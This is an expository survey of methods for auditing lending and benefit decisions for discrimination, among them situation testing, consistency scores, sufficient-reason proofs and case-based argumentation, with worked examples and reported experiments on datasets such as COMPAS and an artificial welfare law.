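Situation testing is a legal technique for comparing pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) adapted it to records of past decisions, and *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) describes the procedure. It finds the *k* people in the protected group who are most similar to the person under review, and the *k* most similar people outside that group. It then subtracts the second group's refusal rate from the first's.

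With *k* set to 2, Anna's matches are the women on €33,000 and €35,000 and the men on €30,000 and €38,000. The lender refused both women and approved both men, so the difference is 1, the largest possible. The approval of the man on €30,000 is the stronger evidence of bias because he earned less than Anna.

This is nearly the same calculation as ABIDE's local gap. A refusal rate is 1 minus a success rate, so the two differences are equal for the same people, but the methods choose people differently. ABIDE takes the nearest people of either sex, and the three nearest to Anna, including herself, are all women. There are no men to compare them with, so the diversity objection has full strength. Situation testing always uses *k* people of each sex, so the objection's strength would be 0. This makes situation testing better suited to small minorities.

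However, the matches may be less similar. Anna's female matches earn within €1,000 of what she does, while her male matches' earnings differ from hers by €4,000. If the file had few men in temporary jobs, the program would match her with men in permanent ones. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that an auditor can set a maximum distance, although some people will then have fewer than *k* matches.

The result also depends on how the auditor measures distance. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns from data how much weight to give each attribute.

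Four matches are very few, and the methods handle this differently. Alvarez and Ruggieri put a confidence interval around the difference, with a margin of error of

*z* · √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *k*],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates and *z* depends on the chosen confidence level. For Anna, *p*₁ is 1 and *p*₂ is 0, so the margin is 0 and the formula treats four people as conclusive. ABIDE is much more cautious. If it uses Anna's five nearest people, who are these four and herself, the size objection reduces the strength of "disadvantaged" from 1 to 0.16 under DF-QuAD, with the same thresholds as in the earlier worked example.

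However, a simple probability calculation can also show an auditor that the evidence is weak. If the lender had refused two of the four matches at random, both would have been women one time in six, so this result is weak evidence of bias by any usual standard. This probability also has a clear meaning, unlike a strength of 0.16. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention exact methods of this kind for small samples. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the type of approximation behind the interval only for large groups, uses Bayesian inference for small ones, and flags groups too small to support any finding.

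Situation testing, like ABIDE, requires the user to name a group to check, whereas IRB would identify sex without this. If we count differences in job, sex and income band (under €30,000, or €30,000 and over), Anna's four nearest neighbours are the other two women and the two men in temporary jobs. These men differ from her only in sex, so (sex, woman) falls to 0.40 and her other two values stay at 1.

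### Adjusting income before the comparison

Situation testing finds no evidence of bias in Beth's refusal. The two women most similar to her earn €27,000 and €29,000, as do the two most similar men, and the lender refused all four. ABIDE's local gap among the same people is also 0. A critic could reply that these men are the wrong comparison. If women in this labour market earn less because of their sex, a man with Beth's abilities and history would earn more than her €28,000, and matching on income hides that disadvantage.

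Alvarez and Ruggieri developed counterfactual situation testing to deal with this objection. Their method chooses the women as before, but looks for the men nearest to an adjusted version of the person. The adjustment comes from a structural causal model, a set of equations for how the attributes influence one another. Suppose the auditor's model says that a woman's income is *U* − €4,000 and a man's is *U*, where *U* stands for everything else that affects income. The program makes the adjustment in three steps:

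1. Work out *U* from Beth's record: €28,000 + €4,000 = €32,000.
2. Change her sex to male.
3. Recalculate her income, which is now €32,000.

The men nearest to this adjusted record earn €32,000 and €33,000, and the lender approved both. The difference in refusal rates rises from 0 to 1.

The finding depends on the assumed €4,000 effect. If the auditor believed that being a woman lowered income by only €1,000, the adjusted Beth would earn €29,000, the men nearest to her would be the two the lender refused, and the difference would return to 0. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that such a model has no ground truth. They see it as the parties' agreed view of the problem, and warn that hidden common causes are hard to test for.

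The paper's main example uses 5,000 invented loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The lender's rule uses only salary and bank balance, but being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average and also lowers the balance. The rule approves about 39% of the women and 61% of the men. (The paper gives 13.5% and 40%, which must be shares of all applicants, because they add up to the overall approval rate of 53.5%.) The table shows how many women each test identified as possible victims of discrimination.

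| Matches from each group | 15 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 | 84 | 204 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 342 | 534 |

With 15 matches, the counterfactual version found all 55 women that ordinary situation testing found, and 233 more. In the additional cases, the lender refused 92% of the matched women and 99% of the men with similar finances, so ordinary matching showed no disadvantage. The lender refused only 5% of the men who matched the adjusted records.

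The 55 cases from ordinary situation testing also need careful interpretation, since the rule never uses gender and gives the same decision to any two people with the same finances. It approves people whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. In these cases, that total is about $224,800 on average for the matched women and $227,900 for the matched men, so the test compared women just below the cut-off with slightly richer men just above it. Increasing the number of matches brings in less similar people, which probably explains much of the rise from 55 to 204 cases. ABIDE would be open to the same error, because none of its objections concerns differences between the two groups within a neighbourhood.

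Alvarez and Ruggieri generated the data from their causal model, so the experiment shows what the adjustment does when that model is exactly right. It does not show how often a mistaken model would lead to false accusations against a lender. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, an earlier causal version by Zhang, Wu and Wu, also tests whether the decisions for two matched groups differ significantly.

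Alvarez and Ruggieri also compared two ways of testing for discrimination across several protected attributes. One is to test each attribute separately and report discrimination only if every test detects it. The other is to treat a combination of attributes, such as being a non-white woman, as a single attribute. The separate tests missed cases that the combined test detected.

An argument graph could represent both sides of the dispute in Beth's case. The claim that sex lowered her income is an objection to the comparison, and the lender's likely reply, that it isn't responsible for the labour market, is an objection to that objection. But ABIDE's argument scheme, as published, has no critical question about causes, so its result favours the lender and doesn't record the dispute.

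### Departures from the neighbours' average

Zemel and colleagues (2013) introduced a score that doesn't require a protected group. It measures how closely each decision matches the decisions about that person's nearest neighbours, and averages the result over the file. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, implements it as

consistency = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |*ŷᵢ* − average *ŷ* of the *k* nearest neighbours of *i*|,

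where *ŷ* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A score of 1 means that everyone got the same decision as their neighbours. AIF360 uses five neighbours by default. According to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Zemel and colleagues chose neighbours by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each attribute.

An older page of AIF360's documentation places the division by *k* so that the formula compares each person's label with the sum of the neighbours' labels instead of their average. With five neighbours, a lender that approved everyone would then score 0.2, although its decisions would be perfectly consistent.

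When each of the twelve applicants is compared with two neighbours, the score is 0.75. The decisions for the two approved men in temporary jobs each differ from their neighbours' average by 1, because their nearest neighbours are women whom the lender refused. The decisions for the two approved men in permanent jobs each differ by 0.5. These four differences add up to 3, and 1 − 3/12 = 0.75.

Everyone else's departure is 0, including Anna's. Her two nearest neighbours are women the lender also refused, so her refusal counts as consistent and the approved men count as the anomalies. With four neighbours, her departure would be 0.5. A lender that refused all applicants would score a perfect 1. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, uses this kind of case to show that treating similar people alike is not enough for fairness.

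The average also doesn't show where the inconsistency is. A score of 0.75 could mean that a quarter of the records are completely inconsistent or that all of them are slightly inconsistent. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, argues more generally that auditors should look for the parts of the data in which a system discriminates rather than rely on a single fairness score.

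Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, who proposed IRB, moved in this direction in *Beyond Consistency* (2025). Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, give the measure they used for each person:

diff(*i*) = |*f*(*xᵢ*) − average *f* of the *k* nearest neighbours of *i*|.

This is the term inside Zemel and colleagues' sum. Keeping it separate for each person lets an auditor see who was treated differently from their neighbours. It does not show which attribute was responsible or, because it is an absolute value, whether the person did better or worse than the neighbours. In the lender's file, it would still flag the approved men before Anna.

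Users do more of the work themselves with the same team's dashboard, the Individual Consistency eXplorer (ICX). According to PyPI's *Individual Consistency eXplorer (icx) Python Package*, they can upload a file of decisions, choose how to group attribute values and measure distances, and see five measures of consistency. They can also view one person's record next to those of the most similar people. An auditor who did this for Anna would see the two approved men if the display included at least four neighbours.

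Neither the per-person measure nor the functions that PyPI lists for ICX use an argument graph. Both retain IRB's comparison with neighbours, but the user now does the reasoning for which IRB used the graph. This avoids IRB's questionable attack strengths, but two users may draw different conclusions from the same output.

Zhao and Ng extend the measure by giving nearer neighbours more weight, and they prove how it relates to the older idea of comparing people in pairs. If any two neighbours' predictions differ by at most *c* times the distance between them, and no neighbour is more than *τ* away, then nobody's prediction can differ from the neighbours' average by more than *cτ*. The reverse does not hold, because a person with a predicted score of 0.5 matches the average of two neighbours at 0 and 1 but differs widely from both. In their version, someone with no neighbours gets a difference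 of 0, because that person's prediction is compared only with itself. As with IRB's empty graph, this can look like fair treatment, so Zhao and Ng also report how many people were compared with someone else.

### Reasons that guarantee a decision

If the auditor can submit records to the lender's classifier, the most direct test for Anna is to resubmit her record with only the sex changed. The classifier would approve it. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use the same criterion, defining a decision as biased if changing only protected attributes could change it.

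Their theory also shows which attribute values were responsible. A sufficient reason is a set of the person's own values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are, and from which no value can be dropped. The lender's rule has three yes-or-no attributes, so there are only eight possible records to check:

| Income | Job | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 or more | Permanent | Approved | Approved |
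| €30,000 or more | Temporary | Refused | Approved |
| Under €30,000 | Permanent | Refused | Refused |
| Under €30,000 | Temporary | Refused | Refused |

Anna is a woman with a temporary job and an income over €30,000. Neither being a woman nor having a temporary job guarantees refusal on its own, because the rule approves some women and some men with temporary jobs. Together they guarantee it at any income, and no other minimal set of her values does, so her only sufficient reason for refusal is {temporary job, woman}.

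Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased if and only if all its sufficient reasons contain a protected attribute. The only sufficient reason for refusing Anna contains her sex, so that decision was biased, but the only one for refusing Beth is {income under €30,000}, so that decision was not. For Beth, the logical test gives the same result as ordinary situation testing but a different result from the counterfactual version.

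For the proof, suppose first that a decision has a sufficient reason containing no protected attribute. Changing the person's protected attributes doesn't affect that reason, which still guarantees the decision, so the decision is not biased. Now suppose that the decision is not biased, meaning that no change to the protected attributes would alter it. The person's unprotected values then guarantee the decision by themselves. Removing values from this set until every remaining one is needed leaves a sufficient reason with no protected attribute. So if every sufficient reason contains a protected attribute, the decision must be biased.

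A woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 would have two sufficient reasons for her refusal, {income under €30,000} and {temporary job, woman}. The first contains no protected attribute, so her refusal is not biased. But the second does contain one, which shows that the classifier is biased, because Darwiche and Hirth also prove that a classifier makes a biased decision somewhere if any of its decisions has such a reason. An auditor could therefore discover the lender's bias while examining a refusal that its income rule justified.

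The test also detects cases that changing one attribute at a time would miss. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. His sufficient reasons are {good grades, male} and {good grades, rich hometown}. If sex and hometown are both protected, the decision is biased, but changing only one would leave him admitted. An auditor who relied on resubmitting records would have to try every combination of protected values.

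None of the neighbour-based methods offers this kind of proof, but such a proof requires the classifier's complete decision function in a form that a logic program can handle. Darwiche and Hirth work with classifiers, including some Bayesian networks and some neural networks, that other programs have translated, or compiled, into logical circuits. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) warns that a decision may have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them all can be impractical. With a suitable circuit, a program can instead build a compact representation of all the reasons in time proportional to the circuit's size, and use it to test for bias. Compilation can still be impractical, because some classifiers have no circuit of manageable size.

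*On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) characterises every biased decision a classifier could make. Its efficient procedure needs both the classifier and its negation to be written as logical formulas in a standard form.

The proof covers only the classifier's inputs. Under this definition, a model with no field for sex cannot make a decision biased by sex, even if another input closely tracks it. Earnest's student loan model would pass unless the auditor marked its input for college default rates as protected. Darwiche and Hirth do list postcode as an example of an attribute one might protect. IRB and ABIDE could still detect a racial pattern in the decisions if the auditor's file included race, but they could not prove what caused it.

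### Reasons from a sample of decisions

Often the auditor has only the file of decisions. The auditor can still look for minimal sets of values that always went with the same decision, but such a set may fail for applicants who are not in the file. *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, 2023) uses formal argumentation to handle this uncertainty. Each set becomes an argument that people with these values get this decision. Two arguments attack each other if they give different decisions and someone could fit both.

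The lender refused all six women in the file, so the file supports the argument "women are refused". It also supports "people with a permanent job and at least €30,000 are approved", because the only two such applicants, both men, got the loan. Both arguments would apply to a woman with a permanent job and €33,000, and the file does not show what would happen to her.

The two arguments therefore attack each other, as in the Nixon diamond, and the grounded extension accepts neither, so Anna's refusal has no accepted reason. A less cautious rule could keep "women are refused", which is false as a general statement about this lender. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier prove that no method that works from a sample can both give every decision a reason and ensure that the reasons never conflict.

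The auditor can use the conflict to decide what evidence to look for. If the auditor finds that the lender approved a woman with a permanent job and €33,000, "women are refused" is no longer consistent with the file. The minimal set for Anna then becomes {temporary job, woman}, which nothing attacks and which is her true sufficient reason. IRB could not have reported the job, because the approved neighbours most similar to Anna also had temporary jobs.

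Here the graph keeps two explanations that both fit the data and identifies the applicant whose outcome would decide between them, which a difference in refusal rates cannot do. The case for using ABIDE instead of situation testing is weaker, because the two calculate the same gap and an exact statistical test can account for a small sample. ABIDE's advantage is that it combines the objections and the results from several neighbourhoods in one calculation that people can inspect. An auditor who can query the classifier should start by changing the protected attributes and resubmitting the record, since this settles whether the classifier used them for that person.

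| Method | Access needed | Output | Guarantee | What people can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | File of decisions, named group | Difference in refusal rates between matched groups | None about the cause | Distance measure, number and closeness of matches |
| Counterfactual situation testing | File, named group, classifier, causal model | The same difference after adjusting the person's record | Depends on the causal model being right | Every equation in the model, and the matches |
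| Consistency score and per-person measure | File of decisions | One score for the file, or one departure per person | None about protected attributes | Distance measure, number of neighbours |
| Sufficient reasons | The whole classifier as a logical formula or circuit | Minimal sets of values that force the decision | Proof of whether the decision depended on protected inputs | The choice of protected attributes |
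| Sample-based reasons | File of decisions | Reasons that fit the file, and conflicts between them | Each reason holds within the file | Any reason, by finding a counterexample |
| IRB | File of decisions | The person's lowest-weighted attribute values | The right attribute, if approved neighbours differ in only that one and everyone shares the rest | Neighbours, attribute bands, attack strengths |
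| ABIDE | File of decisions, named group | Strength of the bias argument | Equals the gap in success rates for one unchallenged neighbourhood under DF-QuAD | Success rates, objections, thresholds, semantics |

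## Can past cases and stated rules expose unjustified decisions?

Anna's strongest comparison in the lender's file was with the man who earned €4,000 less than she did and still got the loan. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument, meaning that if a weaker claim succeeded, a stronger one should too. Researchers in AI and law have developed formal versions that an auditor can apply to a file of past decisions. The two people don't have to resemble each other closely, so the auditor needs no distance measure, but the auditor must know which side each fact in the file favours.

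### Stronger and weaker claims

In this literature, a factor is a fact that favours one side of a dispute. In American trade-secrets law, which supplied many of the early examples, a defendant who bribed an employee has a factor against them, while a product that anyone could reverse-engineer is a factor in their favour. The philosopher John Horty gave the a fortiori rule a precise form. A past decision for one side forces the same decision in a new case if the new case has every factor for that side that the old one had, and no factor against it that the old one lacked. If the old case had factors *P* for the winning side and *C* against it, and the new case has *P*′ and *C*′, the condition is

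*P* ⊆ *P*′ and *C*′ ⊆ *C*.

Facts with a range of values, called dimensions, work the same way. The new case must favour the outcome at least as strongly as the old one on each dimension. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 30-year-old with five prior offences who was classed as high-risk. If younger age and more prior offences both point towards high risk, a 24-year-old with ten prior offences must be classed as high-risk too.

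Suppose a benefits office has decided three claims:

| Claimant | For the claim | Against the claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | Contributions paid | Savings over the limit, late application | Granted |
| Olga | Over pension age | Late application | Refused |
| Rosa | Contributions paid, over pension age | Late application | Refused |

Rosa had everything in her favour that Martin had, and nothing against her that he did not also have. The grant to Martin therefore requires a grant to Rosa, so her refusal conflicts with it. Olga's refusal does not, because she had not paid her contributions and Martin had.

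The office might defend its decision by pointing to Olga, who also applied late. The dispute then has three arguments:

- *O*: The office should refuse Rosa, as it refused Olga.
- *M*: The office granted Martin's claim, which was weaker than Rosa's.
- *C*: Rosa had paid her contributions, and Olga had not.

```
M ──→ O ←── C
```

Nothing attacks *M* or *C*, so the grounded extension accepts both and rejects *O*.

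The rule shows that two decisions conflict, but not which of them is wrong. Rosa's refusal also forces a refusal for Martin, so the office may have been too generous to him. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that conflicts are always mutual in this way. The two decisions may also differ for a good reason that nobody recorded.

### Precedents as exceptions

In 2016, Čyras, Satoh and Toni proposed a way to decide new cases with a graph of old ones, called abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, or AA-CBR. A case is a set of features with one of two outcomes. The user also chooses a default outcome, which applies to a case with no features. The program then builds and evaluates the graph as follows:

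1. Every past case is an argument, and so is the default.
2. A case attacks another with the opposite outcome if it has all the other's features and at least one more. It does not attack if a third case with the attacker's outcome lies between the two.
3. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature it lacks, because such a precedent is irrelevant to it.
4. If the grounded extension contains the default, the new case gets the default outcome. Otherwise it gets the opposite one.

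*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) describes each case as an exception to the cases it attacks.

If refusal is the default, AA-CBR refuses Rosa's claim. Martin's grant attacks the default, and Olga's refusal does not attack Martin's grant because she lacked two of his features. But Rosa's case attacks Martin's grant because he had savings over the limit and she does not, so the default stands. If Rosa had also had savings over the limit, Martin's grant would have been relevant and she would have got the benefit.

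This happens because AA-CBR does not record which side a feature favours. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) points out that Horty's theory does record this. One remedy is to list only favourable facts as features, replacing "savings over the limit" with "savings within the limit". AA-CBR then grants Rosa's claim, but whoever prepares the file must already know that savings count against a claimant.

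AA-CBR also reproduces discrimination in past cases, but its graph makes the discrimination visible. Suppose the office granted a claim with the features {contributions paid, over pension age} and refused one with {contributions paid, over pension age, woman}. The refusal attacks the grant as an exception. AA-CBR will refuse the next woman with these features but grant the claim of a man with the first two, since the refusal is irrelevant to him. The graph shows that the refused case differs from the granted one only by the added feature "woman".

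### Defending a classifier's decision

*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) presents a model that takes the direction of each factor into account. The model tries to defend a classifier's output with cases from the classifier's training data, and makes no predictions of its own. It needs those cases, but no access to the classifier's internals.

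The defence is a game between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent opens with a past case that had the same outcome as the new case. No other past case with that outcome may have only some of the chosen case's relevant differences from the new case. The opponent can reply that the new case lacks a factor that supported the old outcome, or that it has a new factor against that outcome. The opponent can also cite a past case that went the other way.

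The proponent must answer each objection. In Prakken and Ratsma's example, a plaintiff won an earlier trade-secrets case in which the defendant had used deceit, whereas the defendant in the new case used bribery. The proponent can answer that bribery substitutes for deceit, because both are questionable ways to obtain a secret. The proponent can also answer that a difference favouring the outcome cancels one that counts against it. Each answer changes the precedent slightly, until no relevant differences from the new case remain. The changed precedent then defeats any case the opponent has cited for the other side.

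In Rosa's case, the proponent cites Olga and the opponent replies with *M* and *C*. A real answer to *C* would need some respect in which Rosa's claim was weaker than Olga's, and there is none. But the rules also allow an empty answer, which amounts to saying that the difference doesn't matter. If the proponent uses it (*E*), Olga's case becomes a refusal of someone exactly like Rosa (*O*′), and this rewritten precedent attacks Martin's:

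```
O′ ──→ M ──→ O ←── C ←── E
```

The grounded extension now contains *O*, so the proponent has won. Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win if there is a suitable precedent to cite and every objection has some answer, even an empty one. An auditor should therefore look at what the proponent had to assume, and not treat the win as a sign that the decision was justified. To defend refusing Rosa, the office must hold that her contributions made no difference and accept that its own decisions contradict each other. If the auditor bans empty answers, the office has no defence.

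Prakken and Ratsma tested the model on public data about mushrooms, telecom customers and university applicants. In over 90% of the cases in each full data set, the proponent could cite a precedent with no relevant differences, so there was little to argue about. Cases also had many equally good precedents, between 77 and 106 per case on average, which makes choosing one rather arbitrary.

An unanswerable precedent is also weak evidence that a classifier was right, because a large file with many contradictory cases contains a good precedent for almost any decision. The researchers trained a logistic regression model on the telecom data to predict which customers would leave. The proponent had such a precedent for 96.9% of the model's correct predictions and 93.5% of its incorrect ones. The gap was wider for another classifier's predictions about university admission (95.1% and 68.8%).

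### How consistent are real files?

Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how often decisions in a data set conflict under the a fortiori rule. A case is consistent if no other case forces the opposite outcome for it, and a data set's consistency is the percentage of its cases that are consistent. Unlike the neighbour-based consistency score, this measure does not compare two people if each has some advantage over the other. The first three figures below come from Prakken and Ratsma, and van Woerkom and colleagues got the same or nearly the same results when they repeated the measurements.

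| Data | What determined the outcome | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Whether the species is edible | 98.8% |
| University applicants | Estimated chance of admission | 79.8% |
| Telecom customers | Whether the customer left | 48.4% |
| COMPAS defendants | Whether the person reoffended within two years | 8% |
| COMPAS defendants, relabelled | A fixed rule about age and prior offences | 100% |
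| Artificial welfare claims | A fixed rule with six conditions | 48.5% or 71.1% |
| Welfare claims, simplified | A fixed rule with five conditions | 100% |

Only 473 of the 5,873 COMPAS cases were consistent, and a few unusual cases caused much of the conflict. One was a 23-year-old man with eleven prior offences who did not reoffend. Treating his case as a precedent would require the label "did not reoffend" for 1,765 people who did. But these labels record what people did after their arrest, and precedent does not govern that behaviour.

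To check this explanation, van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and prior offences and replaced the outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. This made the file fully consistent. An auditor should therefore apply the test to decisions, not to what happened to people afterwards.

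The same team did this for COMPAS itself in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (2024). Across 11,671 assessments, the tool's risk scores were between 0% and 14% consistent, depending on the score and on how the researchers set the direction of each factor. They don't conclude that COMPAS is arbitrary, because the tool uses information missing from the public file, such as a person's drug problems, and two people whose scores seem inconsistent may differ in one of these respects.

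The recommended level of supervision was a better test, because it depends mainly on risk scores that the file does contain. Consistency was 84% when the researchers used the raw scores and 100% when they used those scores converted to a scale from 1 to 10. A correct conversion could not raise consistency, because it keeps people in the same order and can only add ties, which create more conflicts. The researchers traced the problem to faulty conversions in the data. For example, one man with a raw score of 0.14 had a converted score of 7, while another with a raw score of 0.11 had an 8. As far as they know, nobody had noticed this before, although many researchers had studied the file for years. This is the best evidence so far that precedent checks can find real errors.

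The artificial welfare claims show that correct decisions can also produce a low consistency figure. A computer program labelled all 99,988 claims correctly according to a written rule, so none of the decisions was unjustified. Yet at least 28.9% of the cases were inconsistent. One condition in the rule is that the claimant must live near the hospital if the patient is staying there, and far from it if the patient is an out-patient. The a fortiori rule assumes that every factor has a fixed direction, but whether distance favours a claim depends on the type of patient. The consistency figure was 71.1% when one statistical method happened to treat distance as slightly favourable, and 48.5% when another treated it as slightly unfavourable. When the researchers removed distance, type of patient and sex, and adjusted the rule to match, no conflicts remained.

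### Accuracy without the right reasons

If an auditor knows the rule that decisions should follow, the auditor can test a classifier against it directly. The artificial welfare law comes from an early experiment of this kind, which Bench-Capon (1993) described in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*. The law pays pensioners for visits to a spouse in hospital, on six conditions:

- The claimant is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
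- The claimant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
- The claimant is the patient's spouse.
- The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
- The claimant's capital is no more than 3,000 pounds.
- The hospital is near enough for an in-patient, or far enough away for an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained three neural networks on 2,400 invented claims, half of them valid. Each claim had 12 relevant inputs and 52 irrelevant ones. On 2,000 new claims, the networks were right between 98.75% and 99.25% of the time.

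The next test claims met every condition except, in some cases, the one about age and sex. The claimants were men and women aged 0 to 100, in steps of five years. Two of the networks approved nearly all of them, including the children. The third used age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the age limits for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. All three ignored the condition about distance.

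The networks could score so well because most invalid claims in the ordinary test failed several conditions at once. Of every 1,200 invalid claims, the program made 200 to fail each of the six conditions and filled in the other details at random. A network that checked only four conditions would catch the 800 claims made to fail those four. Bench-Capon assumed that each of the four would also catch half of the remaining claims by chance, which leaves 25 of the other 400 undetected. That is 25 errors in 2,400 valid and invalid claims, or about 99% accuracy. When each invalid claim failed only one condition, the networks' accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

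The third network is the most interesting for a fairness audit. The law allows a five-year difference between men and women, but the network applied one three times as large. Its 98.75% accuracy did not reveal this, and an auditor could discover it only by varying age and sex while keeping everything else valid.

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and turned it into a general method. An auditor checks that a classifier is accurate, uses expert knowledge to build a test set for each condition, and then compares the classifier's answers with the correct ones. The test set for age and sex and the one for patient type and distance each had 40,000 claims in which only the tested condition could fail. The researchers trained some networks on ordinary claims and others on claims that failed at most one condition.

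| Training data | Ordinary test | Invalid claims fail one condition | Age and sex | Patient and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary claims | 99% | 71–73% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary claims | 99.8% | 81–83% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 50,000 claims failing at most one condition (one network) | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A network that approved everyone would score 50% on the last test. The first group of networks seems to have further gaps. A network that ignored two conditions and applied the other four perfectly would score 83% on the test in the second column, and these networks scored at least ten points lower.

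Training on twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little, whereas training on claims that failed just one condition nearly solved the problem. Bench-Capon suggested that real claims may be more like these, because people with no chance of a benefit seldom apply for it. But an auditor who doesn't know the conditions can't tell which kind of data a classifier learned from.

Steging and colleagues found a similar problem in networks trained on a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they caused. These rules have exceptions, and Verheij had already represented them as a graph of arguments and attacks. Networks trained on 500 examples decided about 96% or more of all 1,024 possible cases correctly, but they largely ignored the condition that the act can be imputed to the person. According to the paper, they wrongly found a duty to pay in 87.5% of the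 test cases where only this condition failed. That figure does not quite fit the reported accuracy of 91% to 94% on the same test, which implies an error rate of roughly 50% to 70% in those cases, though either rate would be unacceptable in a court.

### When the past is consistently unfair

A consistency check compares an office's decisions only with each other, so an office that has always discriminated in the same way can pass. Suppose the benefits office treats being a woman as a factor against a claim. Martin's grant then no longer requires the office to grant Rosa's claim, because she has a factor against her that he lacked. The three decisions are therefore consistent.

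This factor can enter a program without anyone adding it deliberately. Researchers often let a program learn from the data which outcome each attribute favours, and a program that learns from an office's biased refusals will count being a woman against the next claimant. Van Woerkom and colleagues also show that the outcome an attribute appears to favour can change with the statistic used. In the COMPAS data, one statistic ranks white people as the least likely to reoffend, while another ranks Asian people as the least likely and white people a little past the middle of the list. The rankings differ largely because the first statistic is unreliable for small groups.

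Barring protected attributes from serving as factors restores the conflict between Martin and Rosa, which the office then has to explain. But the office could still use a proxy, such as career breaks, if more women than men have taken them.

An auditor can expose the proxy by testing the classifier against an independent rule. The welfare law doesn't mention career breaks, so the auditor can add a career break to valid claims and see whether the classifier starts to refuse them. Bench-Capon concluded that only independent knowledge of the domain can show whether a classifier's reasons are sound. For a state benefit, that knowledge is in the legislation, but a private lender may have no written rule except its own scoring model, leaving the auditor nothing to test the model against.

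The rule itself may also cause the unequal treatment. A network that had learned the welfare law perfectly would pay a 62-year-old woman and refuse a 62-year-old man with an otherwise identical claim, and it would pass every test that Steging and colleagues designed. An auditor who barred sex as a factor and ran a consistency check would flag the decision to refuse the man as a conflict. The results differ because the tests are based on the law's distinction between men and women, while the auditor's check excludes it. Neither method can determine whether that distinction is justified.

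## When do these methods give the wrong answer?

IRB and ABIDE can miss a bias that fully determined a decision, and they can report bias where a lender treated everyone alike. Most of these errors arise when the auditor decides whom to compare and which facts to record, before any argument gets a weight, so changing the gradual semantics would not remove them.

### A distance measure that hides the bias

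Waller and colleagues tested IRB on a known bias. They added an attribute to the held-out part of the Adult data and set it to 0 or 1 at random for each person. Their classifier refused everyone with a 0 and approved everyone with a 1, regardless of their other attributes. A perfect method would have identified the added attribute as the reason for every refusal.

| Neighbours | Refused people for whom IRB found the bias | Expected if the choice of neighbours had ignored the planted attribute |
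|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.4% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 76.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 85.3% | Over 99.9% |

The last column follows from the random split. Half of all people have a 1, so the chance that none of *k* neighbours has a 1 is 0.5 to the power *k*, or about 3% for five neighbours.

In the cases that IRB missed, all the neighbours had a 0 too, so the graph contained no attacks. The main cause is that the Hamming distance includes the planted attribute and so favours neighbours with the same value. This accounts for all but about 3 of the 43.6 percentage points. Only those 3 points come from the limitation of individual fairness that Waller and colleagues give as the explanation.

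Suppose a refused person has a 0 for the planted attribute. Two people in the file, the twins, match this person in every original attribute, and twenty others differ in one. Half of each group has a 0 for the planted attribute. The twin with a 0 is at distance 0. Eleven people are at distance 1: the approved twin, who has a 1, and the ten refused people who have a 0 but differ in one original attribute. If IRB fills its four remaining places from these eleven at random, it picks the approved twin only 36% of the time. If the distance ignored the planted attribute, both twins would be at distance 0, so the approved one would always be among the neighbours.

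IRB put the planted attribute among the weakest arguments whenever at least one neighbour was approved. But every approved neighbour differed from the person in that attribute by design, so the test mainly measures how often a neighbourhood contains anyone with the other decision.

A larger neighbourhood helps, as the table shows, but it brings in people who are less similar. A better remedy is to leave the suspect attribute out of the distance calculation but keep it in the graph. However, the auditor must then know which attribute to suspect, and IRB's main advantage was that the auditor didn't have to name one. The auditor could instead repeat the search, leaving out a different attribute each time, but this requires many more checks.

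Waller and colleagues suggest that whoever prepares the data should first reduce strong correlations between protected attributes and outcomes, which would leave IRB to find the less obvious biases, but someone auditing another company's system can't count on this having been done.

### Proxies among the neighbours

These methods can still miss bias when the distance excludes the protected attribute but includes a proxy for it. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in one ethnic group. The auditor drops ethnicity from the distance but keeps postcode, and 95% of the applicants in a refused applicant's district belong to the group. Five neighbours from that district will include someone from outside the group only 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). For the other 77% of refused applicants there, IRB has no approved neighbour to use as a comparison. ABIDE at least shows a strong diversity objection in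 such cases.

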